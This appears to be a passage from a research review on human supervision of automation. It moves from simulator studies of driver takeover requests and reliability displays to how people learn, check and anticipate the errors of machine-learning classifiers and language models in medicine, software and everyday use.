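| Request group, intersection, with request | 95% | 37% | 0.7 s before |
| Request group, malfunction, no display | 6% | 0% | 1.2 s after |
| Request group, malfunction, with request | 100% | 41% | 0.6 s before |
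| Reliability group, intersection, no display | 47% | 18% | 0.3 s after |
| Reliability group, intersection, with display | 100% | 94% | 3.0 s before |
| Reliability group, malfunction, no display | 0% | 0% | 1.2 s after |
| Reliability group, malfunction, with display | 94% | 82% | 2.7 s before |

After the takeover request, nearly all drivers put their hands on the wheel in time, but most did not take over before the failure began. Six seconds was evidently enough for them to prepare, and a longer warning might not have removed whatever then kept them from acting.

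DeGuzman, Kanaan and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover request (TOR) effects during different automated vehicle failures*, examined where drivers looked after the request. They tested 19 drivers, apparently the same ones as in Hopkins's request group. The request made drivers look at the road more before the malfunction but not at the intersection, where they were probably looking already. They still took over sooner at the intersection with a request than without one. A driver who foresees a failure may therefore benefit from a prompt to act, even without needing help to notice the failure.

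The results for the malfunction are harder to apply to real cars, which often can't detect a fault in advance. The request therefore helped attention most in the case where a real car is least likely to be able to issue one. *Automated Vehicles* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2020), a presentation of this research, acknowledges that a request may not always be possible and recommends helping drivers understand the limits of their systems.

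Hopkins concludes that with either display, drivers put their hands on the wheel about 2.5 seconds later at the intersection than at the malfunction, but this seems to rest on a misreading. That figure is the difference in how much the displays helped, and they could help less at the intersection because drivers were already readier there without them. With a display, the average times at the two events differ by only 0.9 seconds for the request and 0.3 seconds for the reliability display. Still, once drivers had a warning, foreseeing the failure did not make them put their hands on the wheel sooner. Hopkins suggests that drivers who could see the intersection knew when they would have to act and finished what they were doing first.

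### Twenty-six seconds of notice

Drivers took over much earlier with the reliability display than with the request. Compared with having no display, the reliability display's benefit was 1.8 seconds greater than the request's at the intersection and 2.2 seconds greater at the malfunction. Drivers also steered more steadily with the display than with the request, but only at the intersection.

This does not show that drivers respond better to a graded display as such. The bars began their final fall 26 seconds before a failure, and at 6 seconds the whole display turned orange and the same beep sounded as with the request. The reliability group therefore had 20 seconds more notice. The experimenter also told this group that they could take over whenever they thought it necessary, without waiting for the threshold, but told the request group only to take over when the request appeared.

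The averages suggest that most drivers didn't use the extra notice to take over early. With the reliability display, they typically put their hands on the wheel about a second after the beep and took over about 3 seconds after it, compared with more than 5 seconds after the request. The falling bars may have given drivers time to look at the road and decide what to do, so they needed less time after the beep. The eye-tracking data could test this, but Hopkins had not analyzed them.

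Both displays also seemed to improve the quality of the takeover, as drivers accelerated less sharply and made smaller steering movements. Part of that improvement follows almost automatically from taking over early, because early drivers had no swerve to correct. The simulator canceled the failure if a driver took over before the car veered off the straight road, and a driver who took over before the intersection drove through it normally. These drivers' smoother steering shows that early takeover prevents trouble, but it doesn't show that they would have recovered better from the same swerve.

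Before the malfunction, drivers used the word game 26% less with the request and 40% less with the reliability display. Neither display significantly changed game use before the intersection, where drivers were already playing less. The two displays' effects on game use did not differ significantly.

Drivers' trust rose by 0.5 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale with either display, even though the displays kept drawing attention to failures. Drivers had good reason to trust the car more, because the displays warned them before every failure and gave no false warnings, which made the car more dependable than one without a display. A real display would sometimes miss a failure or give a false warning.

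The workload ratings are harder to interpret. On a scale from 0 to 100, the request lowered workload by 10.5 points in the intersection drives, and the reliability display lowered it by 11.1 points in the malfunction drives. The other two changes were not significant. Drivers gave these ratings at the end of each drive, after two failures. The second failure in the intersection drives, at a left turn, did not go as planned because drivers couldn't foresee it. So although drivers without a display rated workload and trust much the same for both kinds of failure, this is weak evidence about the effect of foresight.

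### Knowing a limit and recognizing it

The Toronto drivers had just learned the system's limits and had experienced one of them. Drivers with less preparation may not recognize a limit when they reach it. In a 1995 simulator study by Lena Nilsson (not the Nilsson of the partial braking experiment), some drivers using adaptive cruise control failed to intervene as they approached a stationary queue that the system could not handle. Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, attribute this to the drivers' belief that it could.

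Drivers did much better with a different limit in *Driver Distraction and Reliance*, a 2005 simulator study by Seppelt, Lees and Lee. The cruise control could not brake as hard as the car in front, and all 16 drivers handled this limit. Using the cruise control in traffic made them slower to respond when the car in front braked, so they were not especially alert.

The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but the cues available to drivers may explain much of the difference in results. When the car ahead brakes hard, its brake lights come on and the gap changes quickly. To a driver approaching it, a queue looks like ordinary slow traffic, which the cruise control usually handles, and the first sign of failure is that the car does not slow down.

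A driver who waits to see whether cruise control will brake for a stationary queue has little time to take over. Suppose a car approaches the queue at 30 meters per second. A working cruise control that brakes at 3 m/s² would have to start 150 meters from the queue, while a driver who can brake at 8 m/s² would have to start at least 56 meters from it. The car covers the 94 meters between those points in about 3 seconds, and the driver has to notice that the system hasn't braked and react within that time. Foresight helps here only if, before those 3 seconds begin, the driver sees the stationary cars and remembers that the system may not brake for them.

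Seppelt and Lee distinguish between cues that a failure will happen and cues that it might. Hard braking by the car ahead makes a braking failure certain, whereas heavy rain only makes a sensor failure more likely. A driver can take over at once when failure is certain, but when it is only more likely, the driver has to decide whether to stop using the automation or keep it on and watch more closely.

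Knowing which cue predicts a failure can even draw drivers' attention away from the road. DeGuzman and Donmez describe a 2017 experiment by Dogan and colleagues, who told drivers that their automation would stop working above 50 km/h. It failed at 50 km/h in one condition, as drivers expected, and at 30 km/h in another. Drivers looked at the speedometer more as they approached 50, but they took over no faster. They had learned when to expect the failure, but they couldn't learn what the surrounding traffic was doing from the speedometer. The Toronto intersection was a more helpful cue because drivers who watched for it were also watching the road they would have to steer along.

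Many drivers don't know the limits. DeGuzman and Donmez surveyed 88 people who owned cars with adaptive cruise control or lane keeping and 224 people who had never used either. Among the owners, 48% believed that adaptive cruise control has no difficulty approaching a stopped vehicle, and 53% believed it has full braking power. These are the same limits as in the two simulator studies. Non-owners were about as badly informed, at 54% and 45%. Owners were more likely than non-owners to believe that lane keeping has no difficulty on city streets (70% against 58%). People don't seem to learn much about the limits from owning these systems, perhaps because they can drive for months without encountering one.

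Among both owners and non-owners, people who understood the systems less well were more willing to do other things while using them. Trust mediated this link for non-owners, as those with a poorer understanding trusted the systems more. These results come from survey answers about what people would do, so they don't show how they actually drive.

### Displays that show how much the system can do

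Designers can make a limit easier to recognize by displaying how close the automation is to it. Seppelt and Lee built such a display for an adaptive cruise control that could brake at no more than 0.28 g, about a third of the car's full braking power. The display showed a yellow shape that moved down as the following distance shrank, grew taller as a collision came nearer, and widened as the car closed on the one ahead. The shape crossed a pair of fixed lines when the cruise control reached its braking limit.

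Twenty-four drivers, half of them with the display, drove in heavy traffic where the car ahead often braked too hard for the cruise control. The failures came in four sizes. In the smallest, the cruise control braked too weakly for 1 second but still kept a gap of about 1.5 seconds to the car ahead. In the largest, it braked too weakly for 5 seconds, and the gap shrank to 0.9 seconds if the driver did nothing. The drivers knew about the braking limit from the start.

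Drivers with the display took about the same time to brake whatever the size of the failure, while drivers without it took longer in larger failures. The sizes differed mainly in duration, and a driver cannot take 3 seconds to respond during a failure that lasts 1 second, so the longer times do not necessarily contradict the usual finding that people respond sooner to larger errors. The clearer result is that drivers with the display braked more often at every failure size and began braking with a larger gap.

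Drivers with the display had no collisions, while those without it had five. The published test gives *p* = 0.025, but it is unreliable for such small numbers. If each collision was equally likely to happen in either group, all five would be in the same group about 6% of the time. One driver may also have crashed more than once, which would further weaken the evidence. The braking data are stronger evidence for the display than the crash count.

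The display didn't help in rain, when the radar sometimes lost the car ahead and the cruise control sped the car up. As the rain grew heavier, the shape on the display faded from yellow to gray, and it froze when the radar failed. Seppelt and Lee think that the fading hid the freezing, which was the more useful sign. The test was also weak, because drivers tended to switch the cruise control off in rain and so met few failures. Perhaps they already knew not to rely on it in heavy rain.

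Hopkins summarizes three other experiments that tested simpler displays. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) showed a face with a doubtful expression 3 seconds before a situation that the cruise control might not handle. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) designed the column of seven bars that Hopkins later borrowed, and linked its level to the car's sensing range. Stockert, Richardson and Lienkamp (2015) projected a bar that changed from green to yellow to red as the cruise control's uncertainty increased.

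| Display | What the car controlled | When drivers saw it | Response to failures | Trust | Other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seppelt and Lee, moving shape | speed | always | earlier braking in traffic | not measured | faster answers |
| Beller and colleagues, doubtful face | speed | 3 s before an uncertain situation | closest approach 1.1 s further from collision | higher | less use |
| Helldin and colleagues, seven bars | speed and steering | always | faster takeover | lower | more use |
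| Stockert and colleagues, colored bar | speed | always | braking about 4 s sooner | higher | less use |

All four displays improved drivers' responses to at least some failures. Drivers spent less time on another task with the doubtful face and the colored bar, but more with the seven bars, apparently because they felt free to look away while the column was full.

Hopkins offers two explanations. One is that drivers who still have to steer must watch the road anyway, so a display can't free them to do much else. The other is that a continuous display gives more advance notice than a face that appears 3 seconds ahead, which makes it safer to look away. The result with the colored bar counts against the second explanation, because drivers could see the bar all the time and still turned to the other task less. The result fits the first explanation, since those drivers were steering.

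Seppelt and Lee's drivers also had to steer, but they did better at the other task when they had the display. That task was answering spoken questions, which didn't require them to look away. In rain, they answered after 2.9 seconds on average with the display and 4.1 without it, and they were just as accurate. The display seems to have reduced the effort of judging the gap, which left more capacity for listening.

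The Toronto results are consistent with the finding that the seven bars let drivers look away. Hopkins counted uses of the word game only in the last 30 seconds before each failure, and the bars were already falling for most of that time. Drivers may have played more when the display was full and less as the bars fell, which would be the ideal way to use such a display if it is accurate.

A simple calculation shows how many failures a display can miss and still reduce crashes. Suppose drivers without a display crash in 10% of failures. With a display, they crash in 2% of the failures it announces but 30% of those it misses, because they are looking away. The display prevents more crashes than it causes if it misses fewer than about 29% of failures. If drivers crash in every failure it misses, the limit falls to about 8%. The calculation leaves out false warnings, which would make people trust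 the display less. None of these experiments seems to have tested what drivers do when a display stays full and the car fails anyway.

Trust ratings are a poor basis for choosing between these displays. Trust fell with Helldin and colleagues' seven bars and rose with Stockert and colleagues' colored bar, yet drivers responded sooner with both. Drivers may have learned from the seven bars that the automation was worse than they had assumed, and from the colored bar when they could count on it.

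### How early to ask

The time budget is the time between a takeover request and the moment the driver has to be in control. A very short budget makes accidents more likely, and a longer one generally leads to steadier takeovers. Beyond some point, extra time adds little because drivers are already as ready as they will be. A request that comes too early can seem like a false alarm, because the driver looks up and sees nothing wrong.

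The right time budget depends on the driver as well as the road. In *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets*, a 2026 thesis from Delft University of Technology, Liang reviews research on the steps of a takeover, predicts how long drivers will take, and develops budgets that adapt to the driver and the situation. Suppose a driver who is watching the road needs 2 seconds to take over, a driver who is reading needs 5, and the car allows both a further 3 seconds to settle. At 30 meters per second, the car must request a takeover 150 meters before the limit if the driver is watching the road and 240 meters before it if the driver is reading.

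Sensors may not reach far enough to give a distracted driver time to take over. Hopkins notes that the manual for one Tesla model gave its forward collision system a range of up to 160 meters. That would be enough for a driver who is watching the road but not for one who is reading. However, many of the automation's limits occur at fixed locations, so a car with a good map could warn of an intersection or a missing lane line well before its sensors detected it. This warning can make up for the driver's failure to anticipate the problem, but a map can't warn of a broken-down truck or a malfunction.

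The Toronto results suggest a difficulty for any method that predicts how long a driver will need to take over. With 6 seconds' notice, most drivers had their hands on the wheel well before the intersection and then waited. A model trained on their takeover times would overestimate the time they need and give them more notice, which might only make them wait longer. To decide how much notice to give, engineers need to separate the time a driver needs from the time a driver chooses to take, for example by measuring when the eyes return to the road and the hands to the wheel. The danger of the situation also matters, because drivers may wait less when they see something they could hit.

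A car may also reach a limit that it will probably handle. In *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested a request for drivers to watch the road instead of taking over. It came 6 seconds before uncertain situations, only some of which required drivers to act. The 32 drivers with automation found the request useful and comfortable. The comparison group of 16 drove manually, so, as Hopkins points out, the experiment can't show whether the request made automated driving safer. Still, the request suits failures that are likely but not certain, because it separates preparing to resume control from resuming it.

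### Foreseeable failures on real roads

Simulator drivers expect something to happen within minutes, and they can't get hurt. On real roads, the warning signs may come after hours of uneventful driving. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot struck a semitrailer turning across its path, killing the Tesla's driver. As Hopkins recounts, US investigators found that the trailer had been in clear view for 10 seconds and that the automation had worked as designed. The driver had more time than the Toronto drivers got from a takeover request, but neither the driver nor the car braked. The investigators concluded that the driver had relied on the system too much and did not seem to understand its limits.

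They also rejected having hands on the wheel as an adequate test of attention, because driving is mainly a visual task. This is also a reason for caution about the Toronto results, in which nearly all drivers who had a display held the wheel in time. A driver can hold the wheel without understanding what is about to happen.

Photographs of the site of a fatal Tesla crash in California in March 2018 showed a faded lane marking where an exit lane left the highway. Hopkins thinks the car probably followed the marking that was still visible. Other Tesla owners tried to reproduce the fault and posted videos in which their cars made the same error. Each of them took over successfully. They knew where the error would happen, what form it would take and roughly the second when it would come, which is about as much foresight as a driver can have. People are also more likely to post a video of a successful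 recovery than of a failed one, so the videos show that a prepared driver can manage the fault but not how often prepared drivers succeed.

Ordinary drivers get less notice. In a 2016 survey by Dikmen and Burns, which DeGuzman and Donmez cite, 62% of Autopilot users had experienced at least one unexpected or unusual event with it. Most of these events involved trouble detecting lanes. Drivers could in principle foresee this trouble from worn or missing markings, but these drivers evidently did not.

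People who know such systems well may watch them more than the rules require. Expert users of automated lane keeping in traffic jams generally stayed attentive, although this class of system lets drivers do other things until it issues a takeover request. They felt they had to stay constantly aware of the traffic to trust the system, and sometimes took over before a request. If ordinary owners drove this way, takeover requests would rarely surprise them. But the experts were cautious because of knowledge that many owners in the Toronto survey lacked.

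Showing drivers more information can take their eyes off the road. Kraft, Naujoks and colleagues (2018) tested two displays in a real car that controlled its own speed and steering. The fuller one showed, among other things, whether the car had detected the vehicle ahead and the lane markings, so a driver could see which part of the system was about to fail. The simpler one showed little more than which systems were on. Hopkins reports that drivers preferred the fuller display but spent significantly more time looking at it and less time looking at the road. Dogan's drivers likewise looked more at the speedometer and less at the road. A display near the driver's line of sight, or a sound when the system's capability starts to fall, might help drivers foresee failures just as well with fewer long looks away from the traffic.

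## Supervising machine-learning systems whose errors are hard to foresee

The Tesla owners who filmed their cars' lane-keeping fault knew what to expect, but someone who asks a chatbot to summarize a contract usually doesn't know where or how it will go wrong. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learned to produce text from a huge number of examples rather than following rules engineers wrote. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the errors of such systems as local and opaque. A model can answer one question correctly and a very similar one wrongly, even if they differ only slightly in wording or layout. Engineers can list the kinds of road on which lane keeping fails, but they would struggle to write such a list for a language model.

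A machine-learning system's errors can look just like correct output. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), fluent language and citations strongly influenced human evaluators and could hide factual mistakes from them. The seriousness of an error is also hard to see in text. A medical report that puts a fracture in the left wrist instead of the right is wrong by only one word, and a clumsy but harmless sentence may stand out more. When the provider replaces the model, any error patterns that users have noticed may no longer hold.

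### How simple and consistent a pattern has to be

People can learn when a machine-learning system errs if the pattern is simple enough. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a game about an assembly line. Online workers saw one object at a time, and an AI called Marvin recommended whether to treat it as defective. They could accept the recommendation or press a button that computed the right answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for pressing the button. Workers couldn't tell from an object's appearance whether it was defective, so they could earn money only by learning when to trust Marvin. At these payoffs, accepting is worthwhile only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time on that kind of object.

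Workers learned, but slowly. One worker, for whom Marvin failed on every small circle, first learned to distrust it on small red circles, then wrongly trusted it on small blue ones, and made most of their mistakes in roughly the first 45 rounds. Workers earned less when the rule for Marvin's failures had two parts ("red squares or small circles") than when it had one. They also generally earned less when objects had more visible features, which gave them more possible rules to consider.

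Consistency mattered too. The table shows the four versions that Bansal and colleagues compared.

| Marvin's errors on objects that fit the rule | Marvin's errors on other objects | Workers' choices |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | improved steadily |
| 85% | 0% | improved steadily |
| 70% | 0% | improved, but fewer than half trusted Marvin when it was right |
| 85% | 15% | stayed close to 50% correct |

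The last row is the most relevant to language models, which make some errors outside their known weak spots. But it may exaggerate how hard the rule was to learn. In that version, accepting Marvin's advice on objects outside the rule earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so workers who had learned the rule had little reason to act on it. Bansal and colleagues also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of the 25 workers in each condition to remove people who weren't trying. This probably also removed some who tried and failed, making learning look easier than it was.

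Workers also had more help in the game than they would in most jobs. They found out immediately whether each decision was right, and they could always get the correct answer by pressing a button.

### When an update moves the errors

Users who have learned where a model fails can be worse off when a better one replaces it. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues introduced the idea of an update's compatibility with what users have learned, and measured it as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

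Suppose a machine-learning system called Marvin classifies 1,000 objects and is wrong about 200, all of them small circles. A worker who knows this accepts the other 800 recommendations and earns $32. The developers then release a version with half as many errors, but the worker still decides which recommendations to accept in the same way.

| Where the new version's 100 errors fall | Compatibility | Worker's earnings |
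|---|---|---|
| small circles | 100% | $32 |
| other objects | 87.5% | $12 |

In the second case, a newcomer who accepted every recommendation would earn $20, so the experienced worker's knowledge now puts them at a disadvantage. The first update doesn't reduce the worker's earnings, and once they notice which small circles Marvin now gets right, they can earn up to $36.

On three high-stakes classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates. They proposed a training objective that penalizes new errors more heavily, but greater compatibility with the previous model reduces accuracy. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, eased this trade-off by tailoring the objective to individual users, who don't all rely on the same parts of a model. The improvement was about 20% on average and up to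 300% for some users.

These experiments used classifiers, which sort cases into a few categories. With language models, developers also have to worry about side effects, because training that targets one behavior can change others. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, to forecast these side effects. Its best forecasts correlated with the measured changes at only about 0.35. Measurements from a different model given the same training predicted the changes better. Testing an update on the cases users rely on is therefore probably more reliable than reasoning about what it will change.

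### Whether language models fail where people expect

Users might not need to learn a pattern if language models failed only on hard questions. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this on 32 models from 2020 to 2023. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information, and each came in 15 phrasings. They rated every question's difficulty from 0 to 100 by how many people would be expected to fail it. They then sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, where an avoidant response gave no real answer.

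The models did better on questions that people found easier. But to stop checking answers to easy questions, a user needs a level of difficulty below which the model practically never fails, and Zhou and colleagues found almost no such levels. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on easy science questions, but on most tasks it improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and high difficulty.

Later models also avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers instead. This amounts to a shift from no advice to wrong advice, and wrong advice reduced accuracy more in the process-control experiment by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues. People who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones as correct. Errors by both the models and the checkers were rare only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where an answer is simple to verify.

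These results are dated because they exclude models that reason at length before answering, as today's leading models do. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from 2024 models, including early reasoning models, but hand-picked examples can't show how common the failures were.

*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested newer models on 339 mathematics problems from the Korean university entrance exam, each with a known error rate among hundreds of thousands of examinees. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.1 solved 93.2%, Claude Opus 4.5 87.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 99.4%. When the models had to answer at once, the problems' difficulty for examinees explained 27% of the variation in the models' average accuracy. With reasoning on, it explained 18%, a correlation of about 0.42.

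Long reasoning sometimes caused errors on easier problems. The open model Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, failed on 11 of 204 such problems that it had mostly solved without long reasoning. Reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4 catch up with the examinees slightly more on the easy problems, but it helped the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly on the hardest ones.

As a model improves, its users have fewer errors to catch but also less chance to learn where to look for them. Gemini 3 Pro's score amounts to about two errors in 339 problems, which is too few for anyone to learn a pattern from.

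How closely a model's errors follow what people find difficult depends heavily on the task. The agreement is strongest in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), where models and people had to find the most likely explanation. Across 160 items, the share of models that succeeded had a correlation of 0.67 with the share of people who did. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026), which tested predictions about moving objects in videos, the correlation was 0.38. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes word puzzles in which more than 80% of people found words such as "data" and "papa", while models missed them more than 92% of the time.

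Experience with one model may not help much with another. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on questions with commonsense traps. Several of the weaker models failed on similar questions, but Claude Opus 4.7's failures overlapped least with those of the other models.

Difficulty is therefore a useful but weak guide to where the system will make errors. Someone who checks only the answers to hard questions will catch more errors than someone who checks at random, but will miss errors on easy questions that a human colleague would never make.

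### Whether people can learn to predict the errors

A user could still learn a model's weaknesses, even if they are nothing like a person's. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

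Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. They were 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance. In the older target-search experiments, by contrast, an aid's errors on easy trials undermined trust. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind a tool's unhuman weaknesses if they can see them clearly. Their participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, which made the pattern easy to spot.

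The bids also moved surprisingly little. If people expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had seen, four more errors in ten would cut its expected value by 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents. People had to write their own instructions for the tool, which may have made the demonstration seem less relevant. But *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured beliefs directly and found a similarly weak response. In that study, 240 people used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about images, with a fixed accuracy for each task. They revised their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence justified.

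They also carried their estimates from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next with one 3 to 4 points higher. In the pasteurization plant, by contrast, distrust of one pump did not spread to independent equipment. A chatbot presents all its abilities through a single text box, so users see no separate parts that they could trust to different degrees.

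Feedback seems to matter most here. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model. Each question had two possible answers, and in the first four discussions the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how often the model persuaded people in a fifth discussion.

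| | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People saw the correct answer after each discussion | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| People did not see it | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

When a model always picks the wrong one of two answers, anyone who notices the pattern can choose the other answer, but people who got no feedback didn't notice it. They answered only about half of the questions correctly by themselves, so they had little basis for judging the model. The model was usually about as persuasive when it argued for a false answer as for a true one. It was more persuasive for the true answer only when people were already very confident in their own answer.

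A model's explanations are a poor substitute for feedback. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4, by then an old model, would answer follow-up questions. When they could read its explanation of an earlier answer, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

### Checking AI output in medicine and software

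Several studies have timed radiologists, who check AI output as part of their job. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI cut the average reading time from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. The whole saving came from images the AI marked as normal, where the time fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. Reading times for images with findings did not change.

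The radiologists therefore sped up on the images where an error by the AI would be a miss. Operators do the same when an alarm stays silent, and it may be sensible if the AI rarely misses anything serious. Reading times alone can't show whether it is sensible, because a radiologist who overlooks a tumor can be as quick as one who correctly finds nothing.

The same review describes a study of AI-drafted reports that measured accuracy as well as time. With a draft to start from, radiologists took 19.8 seconds per chest X-ray instead of 34.2. They also detected several abnormalities more often, such as a widened outline of the middle of the chest (90.8% instead of 84.3%). One of the study's authors worked for the company that developed the model.

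Probably no one can check a draft thoroughly in 19.8 seconds. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment in which radiologists looked for planted errors in 200 reports, such as omissions and mix-ups of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors and less experienced ones 80.0%, and the fastest reader took 25.1 seconds per report. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, radiologists needed between 109 and 193 seconds per report. The comparison is rough because the reports may have been longer than those for chest X-rays. But it suggests that radiologists who work from AI drafts mostly look for what contradicts their own impression of the image and don't verify every statement.

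The severity of errors is harder to record than time. Another review, *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, describes a large study in which radiologists found 70.5% of AI-written chest X-ray reports acceptable, against 73.3% of reports by radiologists. Readers judged that 18.5% of the AI reports and 17.8% of the radiologists' reports had missed something. In a second study from the review, raters found clinically significant errors in both kinds of report. An AI that makes about as many serious errors as a colleague could still be harder to supervise if radiologists don't expect the kinds of errors it makes.

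None of these figures measures workload. Faster reading may mean the work is easier, but a department could respond by giving each radiologist more images, which would leave them just as busy and with less time to deal with anything unexpected.

Programmers who supervise coding agents have an advantage over radiologists because they can run the code and often see within minutes whether it works. People in the persuasion experiments needed this kind of feedback. But tests reveal only the errors that someone thought to test for, so reviewers still have to decide which parts to read closely.

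People reviewing code written by a coding agent will probably choose to check the parts they find difficult. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compared people and small language models on code that had been deliberately made hard to read. Models trained to reason tended to fail on the same tasks as people, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.47, but for models specialized in code the correlation was close to zero. A reviewer who skims the simple-looking parts is therefore assuming that the model fails where people do, which was not true of all the models tested. Today's coding agents run on much larger models, which may behave differently.

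### Stated confidence as a guide to checking

With a reliable signal of the model's uncertainty, users would not need to learn its error pattern. In the icing experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots who saw a neural network's confidence as it changed had fewer stalls. Such a signal helps only if confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that reports 90% confidence in every answer doesn't help users decide which ones to check, even if 90% of its answers are right.

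Suppose a user receives 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong, and has time to check 20. Checking 20 at random catches two errors on average. If seven of the errors are among the 20 answers with the lowest confidence scores, checking those catches seven. But if only one is among them, the user would do better to choose at random.

Language models may sometimes be close to that last case. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave models tasks from a graduate economics exam and separately asked them to rate each task's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The models could identify the very hardest tasks, but their ratings of the rest hardly tracked their success. Adding a red herring to some tasks hurt performance most on those the models had rated as easy. Models' confidence in a finished answer could be more accurate than these ratings, which they gave before working on the task. Still,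 a user who checked only the tasks that a model rated as hard would have missed many of these errors.

A model's confidence is most useful when people can't judge the answer themselves, but it may also be least reliable then. In the video experiment, the model V-JEPA2 was often confident about clips that people were unsure of. On the clips that most people got wrong, it was right 50.4% of the time, close to guessing.

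People could also use their own doubts to decide when to check, but AI advice seems to weaken those doubts. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that the effect in its title held even when the advice was wrong and people were paid for accuracy. The experimenters asked questions about films, chosen because the model was likely to make up an answer.

Disagreement between two models is another possible signal, since it is easy to measure and doesn't rely on either model's confidence. It can't reveal errors that both models make, and these may be common. In the video experiment, the models shared more errors with one another than with people. A second model with different weaknesses should be more useful than a near copy of the first.

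### Which older findings carry over

Some older findings about automation depend on errors following a stable pattern that people can learn, while others depend only on errors being easy to overlook.

| Older finding | Needs a stable, learnable pattern? | With a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| People can correct for a constant error | Yes | Applies to a steady bias, until an update changes it |
| People can save effort by checking mainly in known risky conditions | Yes | Leaves too many errors elsewhere |
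| Drivers who foresee a failure get ready for it | Yes | Users seldom know which answer to prepare for |
| People overlook errors that resemble normal operation | No | Probably applies more strongly to fluent text |
| Wrong advice does more harm than missing advice | No | Favors models that decline to answer when unsure |
| People learn little from errors they never find out about | No | Applies, as the experiments without feedback confirm |
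| Busy people check less | No | Should apply unchanged |

Training people by letting the automation fail falls in between, because in the simulated spacecraft it prepared them only for the kind of failure they had experienced. Such training could prepare someone for a type of error that language models keep making, such as invented references, but it would have to be repeated whenever an update introduced new types. The gauge experiments are more encouraging, since varying reliability kept people watchful even though they didn't seem to know the pattern. An organization could try to produce the same watchfulness by mixing answers with known errors into the work and telling people afterwards which errors they had missed.

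The rule that people should check more often when errors do more harm does not depend on errors following a pattern either. A user may not know which answer is wrong but can usually tell which would do the most harm if it were. Suppose 5% of a model's answers contain an error, a check takes one minute, and the user catches 80% of errors, about the same share as the less experienced radiologists caught. A check then prevents an average of 4% of the harm an error would do, so it is worthwhile when that harm is equivalent to more than 25 minutes of work. By this rule, a user could send a routine email unread but should check every drug dose, even if the question looked easy and the model's confidence was high.
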